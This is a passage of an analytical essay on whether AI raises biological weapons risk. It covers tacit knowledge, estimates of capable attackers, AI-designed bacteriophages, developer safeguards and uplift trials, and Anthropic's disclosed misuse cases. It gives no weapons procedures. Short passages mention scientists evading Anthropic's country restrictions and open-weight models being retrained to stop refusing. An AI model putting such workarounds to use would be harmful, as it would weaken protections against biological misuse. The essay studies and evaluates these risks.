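State programmes had the money, staff and time that terrorists lacked, and they still struggled to copy their own work. In the 1980s a Soviet institute in Russia designed an anthrax weapon and sent detailed protocols and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, but the factory's staff could not make the weapon from them. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that it took five years to produce the weapon there. The staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when scientists from the Russian institute came to work alongside them. Adapting the process to the factory's equipment, staff and surroundings took three additional years of experiments, and the finished weapon differed from the original. Moving the Soviet smallpox weapon between sites caused similar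 problems.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley concludes that people who assess new technologies overrate written knowledge. Scientists may not be aware of everything they do that makes an experiment work, so their protocols leave some of it out. A team's shared knowledge tends to disappear when its members separate, and an organisation's habits can help people learn from each other or stop them from doing so. These problems are worse for covert programmes, because most start with little expertise and then organise themselves for secrecy in ways that hinder learning.

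Fear of discovery also disrupts weapons programmes. She writes that in Iraq, the Soviet Union and Aum, the mere prospect of an inspection or a police investigation could make a programme stop work, move its equipment and perhaps destroy documents and stocks. She therefore has more confidence in export controls and in adding inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention than in early regulation of AI. She also wants researchers to observe what scientists manage to do with AI tools before governments write rules.

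Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that people without a background in the subject cannot tell when a chatbot is wrong, which fits the finding that bad advice held back the novices in the Active Site trial. This obstacle will shrink if models make fewer mistakes. She also argues that even with perfect instructions, the user still has to acquire the skills and adapt the instructions to a particular laboratory. This is harder to answer, but a chatbot, unlike a protocol posted to Kazakhstan, can respond to questions about the user's own equipment and results, which is some of what the visiting scientists did. She accepts that scientists working side by side can put part of their tacit knowledge into words. She does not specify in her article how much of the help at Stepnogorsk was of that kind, so it is unclear how far a chatbot could have replaced the visit.

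The Soviet delays are also an imperfect guide to what a small group would face. Military planners wanted a large, reliable supply of a weapon that behaved predictably, while a terrorist might settle for much less. But a terrorist would not have a team of experts to call on when the work failed.

### Weapons that suit few purposes

Olvera thinks motive is as important as difficulty. Someone who releases a virus cannot choose when it spreads or whom it infects. A state that wanted to protect its own people would have to vaccinate them, which would be hard to hide. She argues that for almost any practical goal, a bomb, a gun, a chemical weapon or a cyberattack is cheaper, quicker and easier to control. A 2024 CNAS report, quoted by Hiebert in *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism*, likewise says that the "unwieldiness and imprecision" of biological weapons make large attacks by states unlikely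 in the near term.

AI can help with planning, purchasing and coordination for any kind of attack, including bombings and cyberattacks. If it makes every option easier by a similar amount, it follows from her argument that an attacker has no new reason to choose biology.

This reasoning applies only to attackers who want something specific, such as territory or a change of policy. People who want to kill indiscriminately, as Aum did, would not mind that a disease is uncontrollable. Olvera accepts that large economic upheavals could produce more people of this kind, and that biological weapons would become more attractive if anyone found a way to aim them. Lack of interest also doesn't explain the whole record. According to LBC, McCallum said in October 2026 that "many terrorists would dearly love" to have a chemical, biological or radiological capability but had not found it easy to get one.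 He didn't say how many wanted biological weapons in particular.

Some evidence also suggests that few people with the skills for a biological attack want to carry one out. The United States awards nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in biological and biomedical sciences, Transformer notes, and attacks have remained extremely rare. But a doctorate in biology does not necessarily equip someone to make a dangerous virus, so the strength of this evidence depends on how many people could make one.

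### Thousands of capable people, or a few dozen

Olvera reports two estimates of how many Americans have the resources to misuse viral genomes. Matt Sharkey of RAND estimated 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities, and thought including the private sector might multiply that figure by 1.5 to 3. Michael Montague, the biosecurity scholar who in 2023 had voiced doubts about AI-assisted attacks, estimated 40 to 70. Both started with a large group and removed people who lacked something they would need.

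| Assumption | Sharkey | Montague |
|---|---|---|
| People at the start | About 100,000 life-science academics and doctoral students | 400,000–700,000, including industry scientists and technicians |
| Have the basic techniques | 75% | No separate reduction |
| Have the right equipment | 20–30% | 10% |
| Know, or could work out, how to get a working virus | About a third | 10% |
| Could work unsupervised for long enough | No reduction | 1% |
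| Result | 6,000–10,000 | 40–70 |

Montague's three reductions multiply to one in 10,000:

400,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 40

Without the reduction for supervision, Montague's range would be 4,000 to 7,000, close to Sharkey's. If Sharkey had applied the same reduction, he would have ended with 60 to 100. They also disagree about skill, since a third is more than three times a tenth, but Montague's larger starting group hides that difference in the totals. They therefore disagree mainly about how hard it is to get a working virus and whether colleagues would notice a secret project lasting hundreds of days, and neither had measured either quantity.

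Sharkey's published figures contain a small error. Taking 75% of 100,000 people and then 20–30% of those leaves 15,000 to 22,500, but Olvera gives 20,000 to 30,000, apparently omitting the 75%. Correcting this would lower his final range to about 5,000 to 7,500, a small change compared with a gap of more than a hundredfold.

A language model might help more people work out the method, but it can't give them a private laboratory. If Montague is right about supervision, a chatbot would barely reduce the largest single obstacle, except perhaps by shortening the project.

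The estimates also change the meaning of the historical record. Nobody is known to have attacked Americans with a laboratory-made virus in the 25 years since the anthrax letters. A statistical rule of thumb gives the highest yearly chance per capable person that is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with seeing no attacks:

highest yearly chance per person ≈ 3 ÷ (capable people × years)

The limit is about one in 83,000 a year with 10,000 capable people, and about one in 580 with 70. Suppose AI gave another 10,000 people the same ability, and they were just as likely to attack. The limit based on Sharkey's figure would allow at most one extra attack every eight years or so, while the limit based on Montague's would allow up to 17 a year. These are upper limits, not forecasts, and they assume the number of capable people stayed constant over 25 years, which it surely did not. Still, a sceptic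 who believes that almost nobody can carry out an attack cannot also cite the lack of attacks as good evidence that almost nobody wants to.

### What the record leaves out

*A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) notes that several senior American public figures and political scientists once predicted that terrorists with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons would cause a "mass casualty event" within five or ten years. It did not happen. Anyone who now makes a similar prediction about AI should explain why it is more likely to come true.

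But a couple of dozen cases are too few to show which barrier held attackers back. Researchers who study cyberattacks have a huge number of successes and failures to compare, as Batalis pointed out to Transformer, whereas with biological attacks nobody can be sure that a lack of knowledge held people back. The three best-known attacks were limited in different ways. The Oregon poisoners did not want to kill, Aum lacked competence, and the sender of the anthrax letters, if he was Ivins, had everything he needed but attacked on a small scale.

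The known cases are probably not all the cases. Nobody noticed Aum's attacks in 1990, and someone whose cultures died in a garage would leave no record. Sceptics can argue that undetected failures show that the barriers are stronger than they look. Those who warn of the risk can argue that more people have tried than anyone knows, and that some of them might succeed with better advice. Both inferences are sound, so undetected failures favour neither side without evidence about why they happened.

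Attackers also choose their weapons partly by what they think they can manage. If terrorists used guns and bombs because biological weapons were too difficult, we can infer little from their choices about what they would do if those weapons became easier to make. Extremists have repeatedly pursued ricin, a poison from castor beans, because it seems simple. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) cites an Indian defence institute's count of more than 40 ricin plots and incidents worldwide since the late 1970s. None caused mass casualties, generally because the plotters' poor technique produced crude and impure material.

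Whether the need for tacit knowledge will remain a barrier to biological attacks depends on technology. Richard Moulange, a researcher at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, discussed "the end of the 'tacit knowledge' barrier" in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Introducing him, Wiblin wrote that AI is "dissolving the barriers that have historically kept biological weapons out of reach". The main example is AI-designed viruses that infect bacteria. Trained scientists built those viruses in a proper laboratory, so they are evidence that experts can now do more, but not that untrained people can. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that people have been announcing the end of this barrier since the 1980s, with synthetic biology, DNA synthesis and the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Those false alarms are a reason for caution about the newest claim, but they can't show that a tool able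 to answer questions will disappoint in the same way. Even the most sceptical of the experts Olvera interviewed expected that general-purpose laboratory robots guided by AI could eventually pass on skills that people now have to learn by hand.

### The alleged ricin plot in India

One recent case may have involved a chatbot. In November 2025 police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a doctor at a toll plaza with illegal weapons in his car, and arrested two other men the same day. India's National Investigation Agency charged all three in May 2026. Hindustan Times' *NIA files charge sheet in mass poisoning conspiracy case* reports that the agency accuses them of planning a mass poisoning with ricin for the Islamic State group, and accuses the doctor of turning his home into a secret laboratory. The charges are still untested in court, according to IBTimes UK's *Bio-Terror Alert*.

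According to a private company's assessment, which Alexe relays, the doctor used ordinary search engines and at least one public chatbot to look into materials and suppliers. Investigators concluded that he had not yet isolated the toxin when they arrested him. Digi24, citing the Guardian, reports that it is unclear whether the AI tools' answers contributed to the alleged plot.

If the report is accurate, the case shows, unsurprisingly, that would-be attackers will ask chatbots for help. It isn't evidence of uplift, because the doctor had a medical degree and was also using a search engine, and dozens of earlier plotters had attempted ricin without AI. To assess uplift, investigators would have to compare the chatbot's answers with what he could have found by searching, and check whether those answers were right. According to the agency, the arrest began with the discovery of illegal weapons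 in a car.

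## Separating the effect of AI from that of biotechnology

Aum Shinrikyo's scientists worked with the biotechnology of the early 1990s. Reading, writing and editing DNA have all become much cheaper since then, and much of that change came before chatbots could answer questions about biology. Some specialists therefore think that if biological attacks are getting easier, biotechnology is the main cause and AI is a small addition. According to Hindustan Times, better sequencing, gene editing and inexpensive laboratory kits were already reducing the barriers when language models arrived.

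Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford University, makes the boldest case that the risk comes from biotechnology itself. *Biosecurity Really* (Endy, Moront and colleagues, 2025), a strategy paper he led for Stanford's Hoover Institution, forecasts futures in which "anyone, anywhere will gain the capacity to source any toxin or pathogen" as biological manufacturing spreads to many small sites (quoted in The Washington Times, 2025). The forecast has no date, so it is as hard to refute as the vaguest warnings about AI. Endy also makes a claim that is easier to check, that building viruses from scratch became routine within the past ten years.

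### What people could do without AI

The best-known evidence is horsepox, a relative of smallpox that had vanished from nature decades earlier. In 2016 a Canadian team recreated it, without using AI, from synthetic DNA, which companies make chemically to order. Press reports put the cost at about $100,000. Stewart's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* dates the work to 2017, when it became public, and the first synthetic virus to 2002. According to enikos.gr, a Greek news site summarising a New York Times analysis from September 2026, such work is now cheaper and technically easier.

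Professional virologists synthesised horsepox without AI, so people did not need AI to build a virus. But their success is poor evidence about what novices can do. It is also not evidence that AI adds little risk today, because AI could add a lot to a danger that was already large.

In *AI and Biorisk*, Batalis assessed the AI tools of autumn 2023 for CSET and concluded that both novices and experts can cause biological harm without AI. Novices can learn the basic science from school courses, student competitions and free videos. In 2022, 161,185 students passed the exam for Advanced Placement biology, an American course that includes a genetic engineering exercise with bacteria. Experts can already make or modify known agents using the scientific literature and their own skills.

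The claim about novices is weaker than it sounds, because "biological harm" covers everything from food poisoning to a pandemic, and Batalis accepts that a lack of hands-on training could stop a beginner from producing anything that works. The Active Site trial later gave a rough measure of this difficulty, with 6.6% of novices who had only the internet for help finishing the core tasks in a fully equipped laboratory. The claim about experts is stronger, but Batalis thought design tools might matter most when someone wanted a new or modified agent.

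She also pointed out that part of any rise in attempts to make biological weapons could come from what people had heard about AI, even if its advice was useless. People who had assumed that such weapons were beyond them might try to make one because they believe a chatbot lowers the barrier.

### Sixteen viruses that infect bacteria

The result of one recent AI experiment would be hard to credit to cheaper DNA alone. *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, by King, Driscoll and colleagues, describes how researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute used Evo 1 and Evo 2 to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. The Evo models are biological design tools trained on DNA sequences.

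The result is older than much of the press coverage suggests. The preprint, which Science News covered in *AI generated its first working genome*, appeared on 17 September 2025, and the journal Science published the study on 6 August 2026. RAND (2026) introduced an October podcast on biosecurity by saying that scientists had shown this "earlier this year", but the preprint was then 13 months old.

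Evo produced about 700,000 candidate genomes, according to The New York Times (2026). The team built 285 of the most promising, and 16 (5.6%) produced working viruses. Some multiplied faster than the natural virus the team had used as a template. Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026) adds that a mixture of the new phages killed bacteria that had become resistant to the natural one, which could make the method useful in medicine.

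The designs are close relatives of a virus that biologists have studied for almost a century. Oliver Crook, a protein chemist at Oxford who was not involved, told the Times that the designs rely on the same underlying biology as natural species. The team trained Evo without data on viruses that infect humans or similar viruses that infect animals, plants and fungi, so it cannot write genomes for viruses that threaten people. Nobody yet knows whether the designs would succeed as often for other groups of viruses. Experts also chose, built and tested every design, so the study shows little about what novices could do.

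It is also unclear how much of the success is due to the AI. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for public comments on preprints, praised the laboratory work but objected that the preprint had no explicit baselines. Evo added little if an older method of varying natural genomes would also have produced about 16 working viruses from 285 attempts, but it was essential if that method would have produced none. The review covers the 2025 preprint, not the version in Science.

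According to Lalitha Sundaram, who studies biological risk at the University of Cambridge, a March 2025 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found that AI tools were most useful for designing molecules such as toxins and could not create a new virus. Part of that assessment was out of date six months later, when Evo had designed working viruses, although only of a harmless kind. The report's other main finding, that AI design tools do not necessarily make the physical work easier, has held up better, since King and colleagues still had to make and test every genome.

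### Endy's view of chatbots and biology models

In September 2026, according to enikos.gr, Endy said that chatbots such as Claude have so far had a relatively limited net effect on biosecurity risk, but that models built specifically for biology could change this. His view fits both his emphasis on biotechnology and the novice trial, which found no significant benefit from chatbots. But he did not quantify the effect or say when biology models might start to matter.

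In the same article, Thomas Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, considers chatbots more important because users can keep returning to them with new problems. The two views are compatible if chatbots help people substantially with a step that rarely stops them.

The distinction between chatbots and design tools may not last, because AI agents could run design tools on a user's behalf. Batalis considered this possibility in 2023 but thought the chatbots of the time were not mature enough. If agents succeed, people will have to separate the effects of the two kinds of AI from each other, as well as from the effect of biotechnology.

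### Why the shares depend on the order of counting

Even someone who knew all the facts usually could not give a single correct percentage for AI's share of the increase in risk. The invented figures below show why.

| Situation | Risk |
|---|---|
| Neither advance | 1 |
| Cheaper biotechnology alone | 2 |
| AI alone | 1.5 |
| Both together | 4 |

The two advances together raise the risk by 3. Someone who counts AI first credits it with the step from 1 to 1.5:

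(1.5 − 1) ÷ 3 = 17%

Someone who counts biotechnology first credits AI with the step from 2 to 4:

(4 − 2) ÷ 3 = 67%

Both calculations are correct. Biotechnology alone would add 1 and AI alone 0.5, for a total of 1.5. The other 1.5 arises only when people have both, and each calculation credits all of it to whichever advance comes second. Averaging the two results attributes 42% of the increase to AI. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value and use it to divide shared gains fairly, but it doesn't measure what AI did.

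The effects of AI and biotechnology probably don't simply add up, because making a biological agent takes several steps and a failure at any of them can end the project. If they did, the combined risk would be 2.5 and AI's share would be a third in either order. Better designs and cheap DNA are each more useful to someone who has both, because they need to know what DNA to order and be able to afford it. The phage study used AI to design its genomes, but it also needed affordable synthesis to build the 285 genomes and cheap sequencing to provide the nine trillion letters of DNA that Evo learned from. AI also makes biotechnology cheaper. War on the Rocks notes that the main recent change in designing proteins that attach to a target has been a rise in the share of designs that work, which reduces the laboratory work needed.

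The two advances can also overlap, as when a ready-made kit removes the need for advice that a chatbot would otherwise have given. If the combined risk in the example were only 2.25, AI's share would be 40% if counted first and 20% if counted second. Counting AI first therefore raises its share when the two advances replace each other and lowers it when they reinforce each other.

For a decision made today, it makes more sense to define AI's marginal risk as the risk it adds to that of biotechnology alone, because cheap biotechnology already exists and nobody expects it to go away. The horsepox work helps establish how much risk there was without AI, but it can't show how much AI adds. So it is a mistake to argue that AI must add little because so much was possible before it.

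The Active Site trial measured the effect of adding AI to modern equipment, though only for novices doing harmless tasks. Because both groups had the same equipment, the trial could not show how much the equipment contributed. To estimate that, researchers would need far more participants, split into four groups that cover each combination of older or newer equipment and AI or no AI.

Marc Eloit, a retired virologist from the Institut Pasteur, applied a different test to the five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026. Wain-Hobson's *Anthropic Park 2* quotes him as saying that he had seen no example "that couldn't have been achieved without AI". His test is whether AI was necessary, which is much harder to show than that it helped. In the invented example, every attack might be possible without AI, but attacks might still happen half as often without it. Eloit added that AI puts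 such work within reach of more people.

### When the attribution matters for policy

Some decisions do not depend on how much of the risk comes from AI and how much from biotechnology. The Biological Weapons Convention applies whatever the method, so, as Sundaram explains, it does not matter legally whether someone used AI. The case for general defences, such as disease surveillance and checks on DNA orders, depends on the total risk, whatever its source. Hindustan Times reports that leaders of the main AI companies want the US government to make these checks compulsory.

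A War on the Rocks article takes this view of defence in general, arguing that AI's near-term biological risk resembles the risk from natural pandemics and older biotechnology. It concludes that the most important preparation is being able to counter the viruses we already know, and that a few measures specific to AI would complete the strategy. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, likewise uses the phage result to argue for building layers of defence now. Someone could support most of this whether they put AI's share at 17% or 67%.

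The split matters more for restrictions on AI itself, because they can at most remove the risk that AI adds. In the invented example, removing AI's effect completely would halve the risk from 4 to 2, which is still twice the original risk. A rule that covered only chatbots would achieve less if most of AI's contribution came from biology models. If Endy is right, stricter refusals from Claude or ChatGPT would do little about the part of the problem most likely to grow. Rules for biology models would also have to deal with open releases. Scientific American notes that the model behind the phages is open-source and that people have already adapted it to other tasks.

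Rules written for laboratory work may not cover work done on a computer. In July 2026 the US National Institutes of Health introduced a policy against experiments that make biological agents more harmful. It told the Times that the policy does not prohibit computer-based research "unless it involves an entity of concern". Smallpox is clearly such an entity, but Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security says that there is no agreed way to judge a virus designed by an AI model. Batalis argued in 2023 that a digital design harms nobody until someone makes it, so governments should write one clear standard for risky experiments that applies whether or not AI produced the design. That would avoid the attribution problem in the laboratory, but only for scientists covered by the rules. She points out that conditions on federal research grants are unlikely to stop a lone attacker,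 because such a person would probably not apply for a grant.

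## Checking what AI developers say about their own models

Conditions on research grants do not apply to AI companies. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, quotes Thomas Inglesby of Johns Hopkins as saying that no US government policy requires anyone to evaluate leading AI models for biological risks to national security. The developer therefore chooses the tests, interprets the results and decides how much to publish. For the newest closed models, whose parameters are not public, most of the public evidence comes from company documents, which mix measurements with opinions.

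### How a developer reaches a finding

OpenAI and Anthropic both have policies with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards. According to *How to solve AI biosecurity*, a model at OpenAI's "High" level could substantially increase "the likelihood and frequency of bioterrorist attacks". Anthropic treats models that reach its CB-1 threshold as able to help significantly with known chemical and biological weapons, and models that reach CB-2 as able to do so with novel ones. A finding that a model has reached a threshold describes the model without its safeguards, so it does not mean that the product on sale would help an attacker.

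Developers usually start with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that companies use parts of LAB-Bench as well as SecureBio's virology test. LAB-Bench tests whether AI can be a useful research assistant, using multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols, DNA sequences and scientific figures. A high score would therefore be a promising sign for drug development as well as a security concern.

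In expert red-teaming, biologists question a model at length, try to get dangerous help from it and judge the answers. They can follow up on a vague answer, which isn't possible with a benchmark. But red-teaming usually has no comparison group, and two experts may judge the same conversation differently. Some developers also run uplift trials, which compare people using the model with people using only the internet.

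No test measures the frequency of bioterrorist attacks, so staff at the company have to judge whether a set of scores amounts to "High". Righetti recommends combining advice from national security specialists with numerical estimates like his. His estimates leave out anthrax and state programmes, which he says need separate analysis, so his method could support only part of a finding about biological risk as a whole.

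### Precautionary decisions

Anthropic's policy requires stronger protections when a model reaches a threshold, or when the company hasn't yet established that the model is far enough below that threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections than any earlier model had needed. *Activating ASL3 protections* says that the company had not determined whether Opus 4 required them. Anthropic had expected one of its next models to need them, and wanted to test and refine them first. It said it might relax them if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

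The protections are narrow. Software checks what users type and what the model answers, and blocks a limited class of information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic designed it to stop people from extracting long chains of help, not to block single facts that are easy to find elsewhere. More than 100 security controls also protect the model's parameters from theft, because a thief could run the model without the safeguards.

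The decision is therefore good evidence of Anthropic's caution but weak evidence of what Opus 4 could do. One reader of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, was confused about how the company distinguishes a model that has reached ASL-3 from one it treats as if it had. The safeguards are the same in both cases, but only in the first has the company claimed that the model reached ASL-3. This difference is easily lost in press coverage.

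In July 2025 OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer. It applied its safeguards for "High" biological capability as a precaution, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Within two months, two leading companies had strengthened their safeguards without establishing that a model had crossed a threshold. This was a defensible way to handle uncertainty, but it also reduced the pressure to resolve it, because a company that has already installed the safeguards has less need to run an expensive trial.

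By 2026 the difficult question was how much models help trained people. That June, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (its report on the models' tests and risks, published at release) that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. But it judged that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. Both statements can be true if CB-2 requires more than significant help to a capable group, so a reader who has not looked up the definition learns little from that judgement.

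Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) explains how the company's view changed. Its tests had clearly shown that 2025 models such as Opus 4 were well short of meaningfully helping a sophisticated user with dangerous research. The company could no longer give that assurance about its current models, so it released Fable 5 with safeguards that restrict a wide range of biology questions. This does not contradict the decision of May 2025, because the safeguards on the older models were mainly meant to stop novices from recreating known weapons.

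### Trials with trained biologists

Some of the most informative numbers in system cards come from trials in which biologists write plans or protocols on a computer. In Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4.5, people with doctoral-level training scored 1.97 times as high on a written virology task with the model as with only the internet. The 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial with 33 participants, also trained to doctoral level. Those with only the internet averaged 37% of the available points and those with the model averaged 64%, a statistically significant difference. The graders judged none of the plans fully viable.

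The ratio between the two groups was smaller for the newer model:

0.64 ÷ 0.37 = 1.73

A score cannot go above 1, so when the internet group scores 0.37, even perfect answers from the other group would give a ratio of only 2.7. The ratios are therefore not evidence that Mythos Preview helped less than Opus 4.5. A developer that publishes only the ratio leaves out the scores readers need to interpret it.

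In OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4, experts with the model scored 0.88 points higher on a 10-point accuracy scale, a difference that was not statistically significant. Converted to the same scale, the gap in the Mythos Preview trial is 2.7 points. The comparison is rough because the tasks and marking were different, but the two results make it hard to maintain that models still give experts no help with planning.

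Sceptics can fairly point to the lack of a viable plan. A plan can earn most of the points and still contain one mistake that would make it fail. In a trial with novices that Anthropic reported in March 2025, even the highest-scoring plan included critical mistakes. However, a trained biologist with a flawed plan would have chances to notice and correct the mistake in the laboratory, which a written test does not allow. The finding that no plan was viable also depends heavily on how the graders defined "viable", and a slightly more generous definition might have produced a more alarming result from the same 33 people.

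Other critics think developers' tests are too reassuring. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that flawed safety assessments rely on the idea of tacit knowledge and on inadequate benchmarks, and so create a false sense of security. Both their complaint and the sceptics' arise because outsiders rarely see enough of a trial to check the developer's interpretation of it.

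### Comparing one open model with another

Reflection AI, an American start-up, released its first open-weight model, Beam, in late 2026. In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company applied a marginal-risk test, asking whether the release would add to the risk from models that people can already download. It rated Beam "Limited" for biological weapons, meaning that it saw no material change in the balance between attack and defence and no material growth in the threat compared with similar open models.

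Reflection tested Beam against 12 other open models. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, 200 questions about routine laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, Beam scored 48.5% and came eighth of the 13. Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max scored about 59%. SecureBio, which supplies the test, says 33% is already higher than the median biologist's score on questions in their own field.

Beam's score therefore looks modest compared with other open models but impressive compared with human experts. Anthropic designed its ASL-3 protections to block help that adds to "what is already possible without large language models", and a developer using that baseline could find the same score worrying. Reflection's comparison with other open models suits the decision it had to make, since people would still have had Kimi K3 if Beam had stayed private. But the result depends on how careful other developers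 have been, because each new model is judged against the most capable one already released.

Repeated comparisons with existing models can also hide a gradual rise. Suppose each new open model makes people 5% more likely to succeed at some task than the previous best model did, and every developer calls 5% immaterial. After ten releases, the total increase would be 63%:

1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63

Beam does not appear to have added to any such rise, at least on this test, because better models were already available. The problem would come from the models at the top of the table, so someone has to compare those with a fixed starting point as well as with their rivals.

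Reflection's scoring could also underestimate what Beam knows. On three of its four knowledge tests, including the virology test, Reflection counted any reply that did not match the correct answer as wrong, without separating refusals from mistakes. It reported refusals separately on the fourth. Beam's developers had trained it to refuse harmful requests, but people who download an open model can train it to stop refusing. The underestimate is probably small for routine molecular biology and could be larger for questions about dangerous viruses.

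Reflection also ran a trial comparing Beam with an existing open model and reported no statistically significant difference. This is weak evidence that the two models are equally safe. To show that a new model is no less safe than an old one, researchers must decide in advance the largest difference they would accept, then recruit enough people to rule out anything larger. At success rates like those in the Active Site trial, ruling out a rise of a quarter would take far more people than that trial had.

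One advantage of Beam over closed models is that anyone with enough computing power and access to the questions can repeat Reflection's benchmarks. Reflection had three other open models mark the free-form answers, so an outsider could repeat the marking too, or check whether human experts agree with it.

### Five cases from inside Anthropic

System cards report test results, but only the developer can see how people use a closed model in practice. In September 2026 Anthropic published a rare account of such use, disclosing five cases of possible misuse of its products for biological weapons. It said it knew of no other private company that had published such evidence.

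All five cases involved working scientists. Two were planning experiments that could make natural viruses more dangerous, one of them at a military research institute. A third applied for a grant to study how viruses related to smallpox escape the immune system, and the other two used computers to redesign venoms or toxins. Anthropic did not claim that any of them intended harm, and it withheld their names partly because naming them could put them at risk.

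In the bird-flu case, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The safeguards limited the researcher to Anthropic's weakest class of models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, for this work. Anthropic estimated that the uplift was limited and consisted mainly of "clerical assistance in data analysis, study ideation and design". Most scientists would not call thinking up and designing a study clerical work. Anthropic may still be right that the models contributed little, since it says neither can do expert-level biology, but readers have only its description of the conversations.

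The smallpox-related case suggests how much more a newer model might do. Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plans. The safeguards did not block it because the proposal was about weakening a virus. Nobody has reported how long the scientist would have needed without AI or whether the application was any good, so the case does not measure uplift.

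Two specialists who read the report before publication were alarmed. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz quotes Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defence, who called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly ran the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, said the cases were real-world evidence of bad actors covertly seeking such help. Both went further than Anthropic, whose head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, told Volz that the company did not know whether the military institute's research "was meant to be weaponised".

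Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, was more cautious. He told Gounder that it is impossible to determine whether the research was connected to a state weapons programme. The viruses already circulate in various places, so there are ordinary reasons to study them, and the American military also funds research on infectious diseases. Getting round Anthropic's country restrictions might indicate secrecy, or it might mean that the scientists wanted the best tools for their careers. A second expert, who asked Gounder for anonymity, also thought the cases could be legitimate research.

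Koblentz would want to check the researchers' publications, the institution's affiliations, its funding and any other evidence that the country has an active weapons programme. An outsider cannot look up any of this without the names. Weber may have had better grounds than the public, but Volz doesn't say whether Weber saw more than the published text.

Anthropic took the cases as evidence that institutions linked to states of concern are doing significant research with both peaceful and harmful uses, and that they evade its restrictions to use Claude. It did not take them as evidence that Claude was about to enable a biological threat. Some press coverage went further. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported that the five cases "provide evidence of capability", but Anthropic had written those words about laboratory tests of models. Scripps News' *Anthropic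 says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* described about 35 further research efforts as potentially concerning, although Anthropic had called most of them ordinary civilian science.

Anthropic found those 35 or so efforts by reviewing 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states. It said some had notable potential for misuse, but did not say how many. If "most" were harmless, the number could be from two to 17. Publishing the number would not have identified anyone.

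### Who can check which claims

| A developer's claim | Who could check it |
|---|---|
| An open-weight model's benchmark score | Anyone with the questions and enough computing power |
| A closed model's score with its safeguards on | Any customer with the questions, while the model is on sale |
| A closed model's ability with its safeguards off | Government institutes and evaluators to whom the developer gives special access |
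| How a trial recruited people and marked their answers | The contractor that ran it, or an auditor with the original data |
| What users asked a closed model, and what it answered | The developer, and any authority with which it shares the records |
| Whether a user meant harm | Nobody, from the conversations alone |
| Whether somebody could complete a weapon with the model's help | Nobody, because no ethical experiment could test it |

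The important claims in this dispute are mostly in the lower half of the table. Government institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute can reduce the gap, because they can test models without safeguards and handle information that nobody should publish. In the United States this depends on companies' goodwill, because they consult federal officials voluntarily, according to Bettelheim and Owens (2026). Their article, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, also reports growing calls for the government to review new models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, might do those reviews.

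In a June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed requiring developers of the most capable models to test them for catastrophic risks, engage external evaluators and keep disclosing results and incidents. The evaluators' independence would depend partly on who chooses and pays them, and whether they can publish criticism without the developer's permission.

A review from another field, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), gives an idea of what good outside evaluation could look like. The non-profit examined Anthropic's argument about the danger of AI automating AI research. It questioned how reliable the kind of survey Anthropic used is, and said the argument overlooked large accelerations that might come before full automation. It wrote one review of the existing text and another that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make. Readers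 can therefore see both the argument and the objections to it. But the review covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models and did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, which shows that even a good outside check can be out of date when it appears.

### How much secrecy is justified

Developers have a strong case for withholding the plans that participants wrote, the detailed tasks and the marking criteria, because a document explaining why each plan failed would help someone else write a better one. If the questions appeared online, future models could also learn the answers in training, and their scores would no longer measure ability.

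Anthropic's reason for withholding names is also sound. The company doesn't claim that the scientists did anything wrong, and a public accusation based on private conversations could ruin a career or put someone in danger. Describing such cases without names is better than staying silent, even if the descriptions are hard to check.

These reasons do not apply to everything that developers leave out. Besides the basic figures of a trial, a company can state how it recruited participants, who marked the answers and how often the markers disagreed. In the bird-flu case, Anthropic could have said how many specialists estimated the uplift and whether they did so independently. Such details contain no biological information, so when a company omits them, readers can reasonably suspect that it did so for convenience or commercial interest.

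When details are too dangerous to publish, an independent evaluator can read them and publish only a conclusion. Anthropic says it shared its findings on the military institute case with government authorities. Officials who have the names could run the checks Koblentz described, then say publicly whether the evidence pointed to a weapons programme, without identifying the scientists.

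## Allowing for the interests behind warnings and denials

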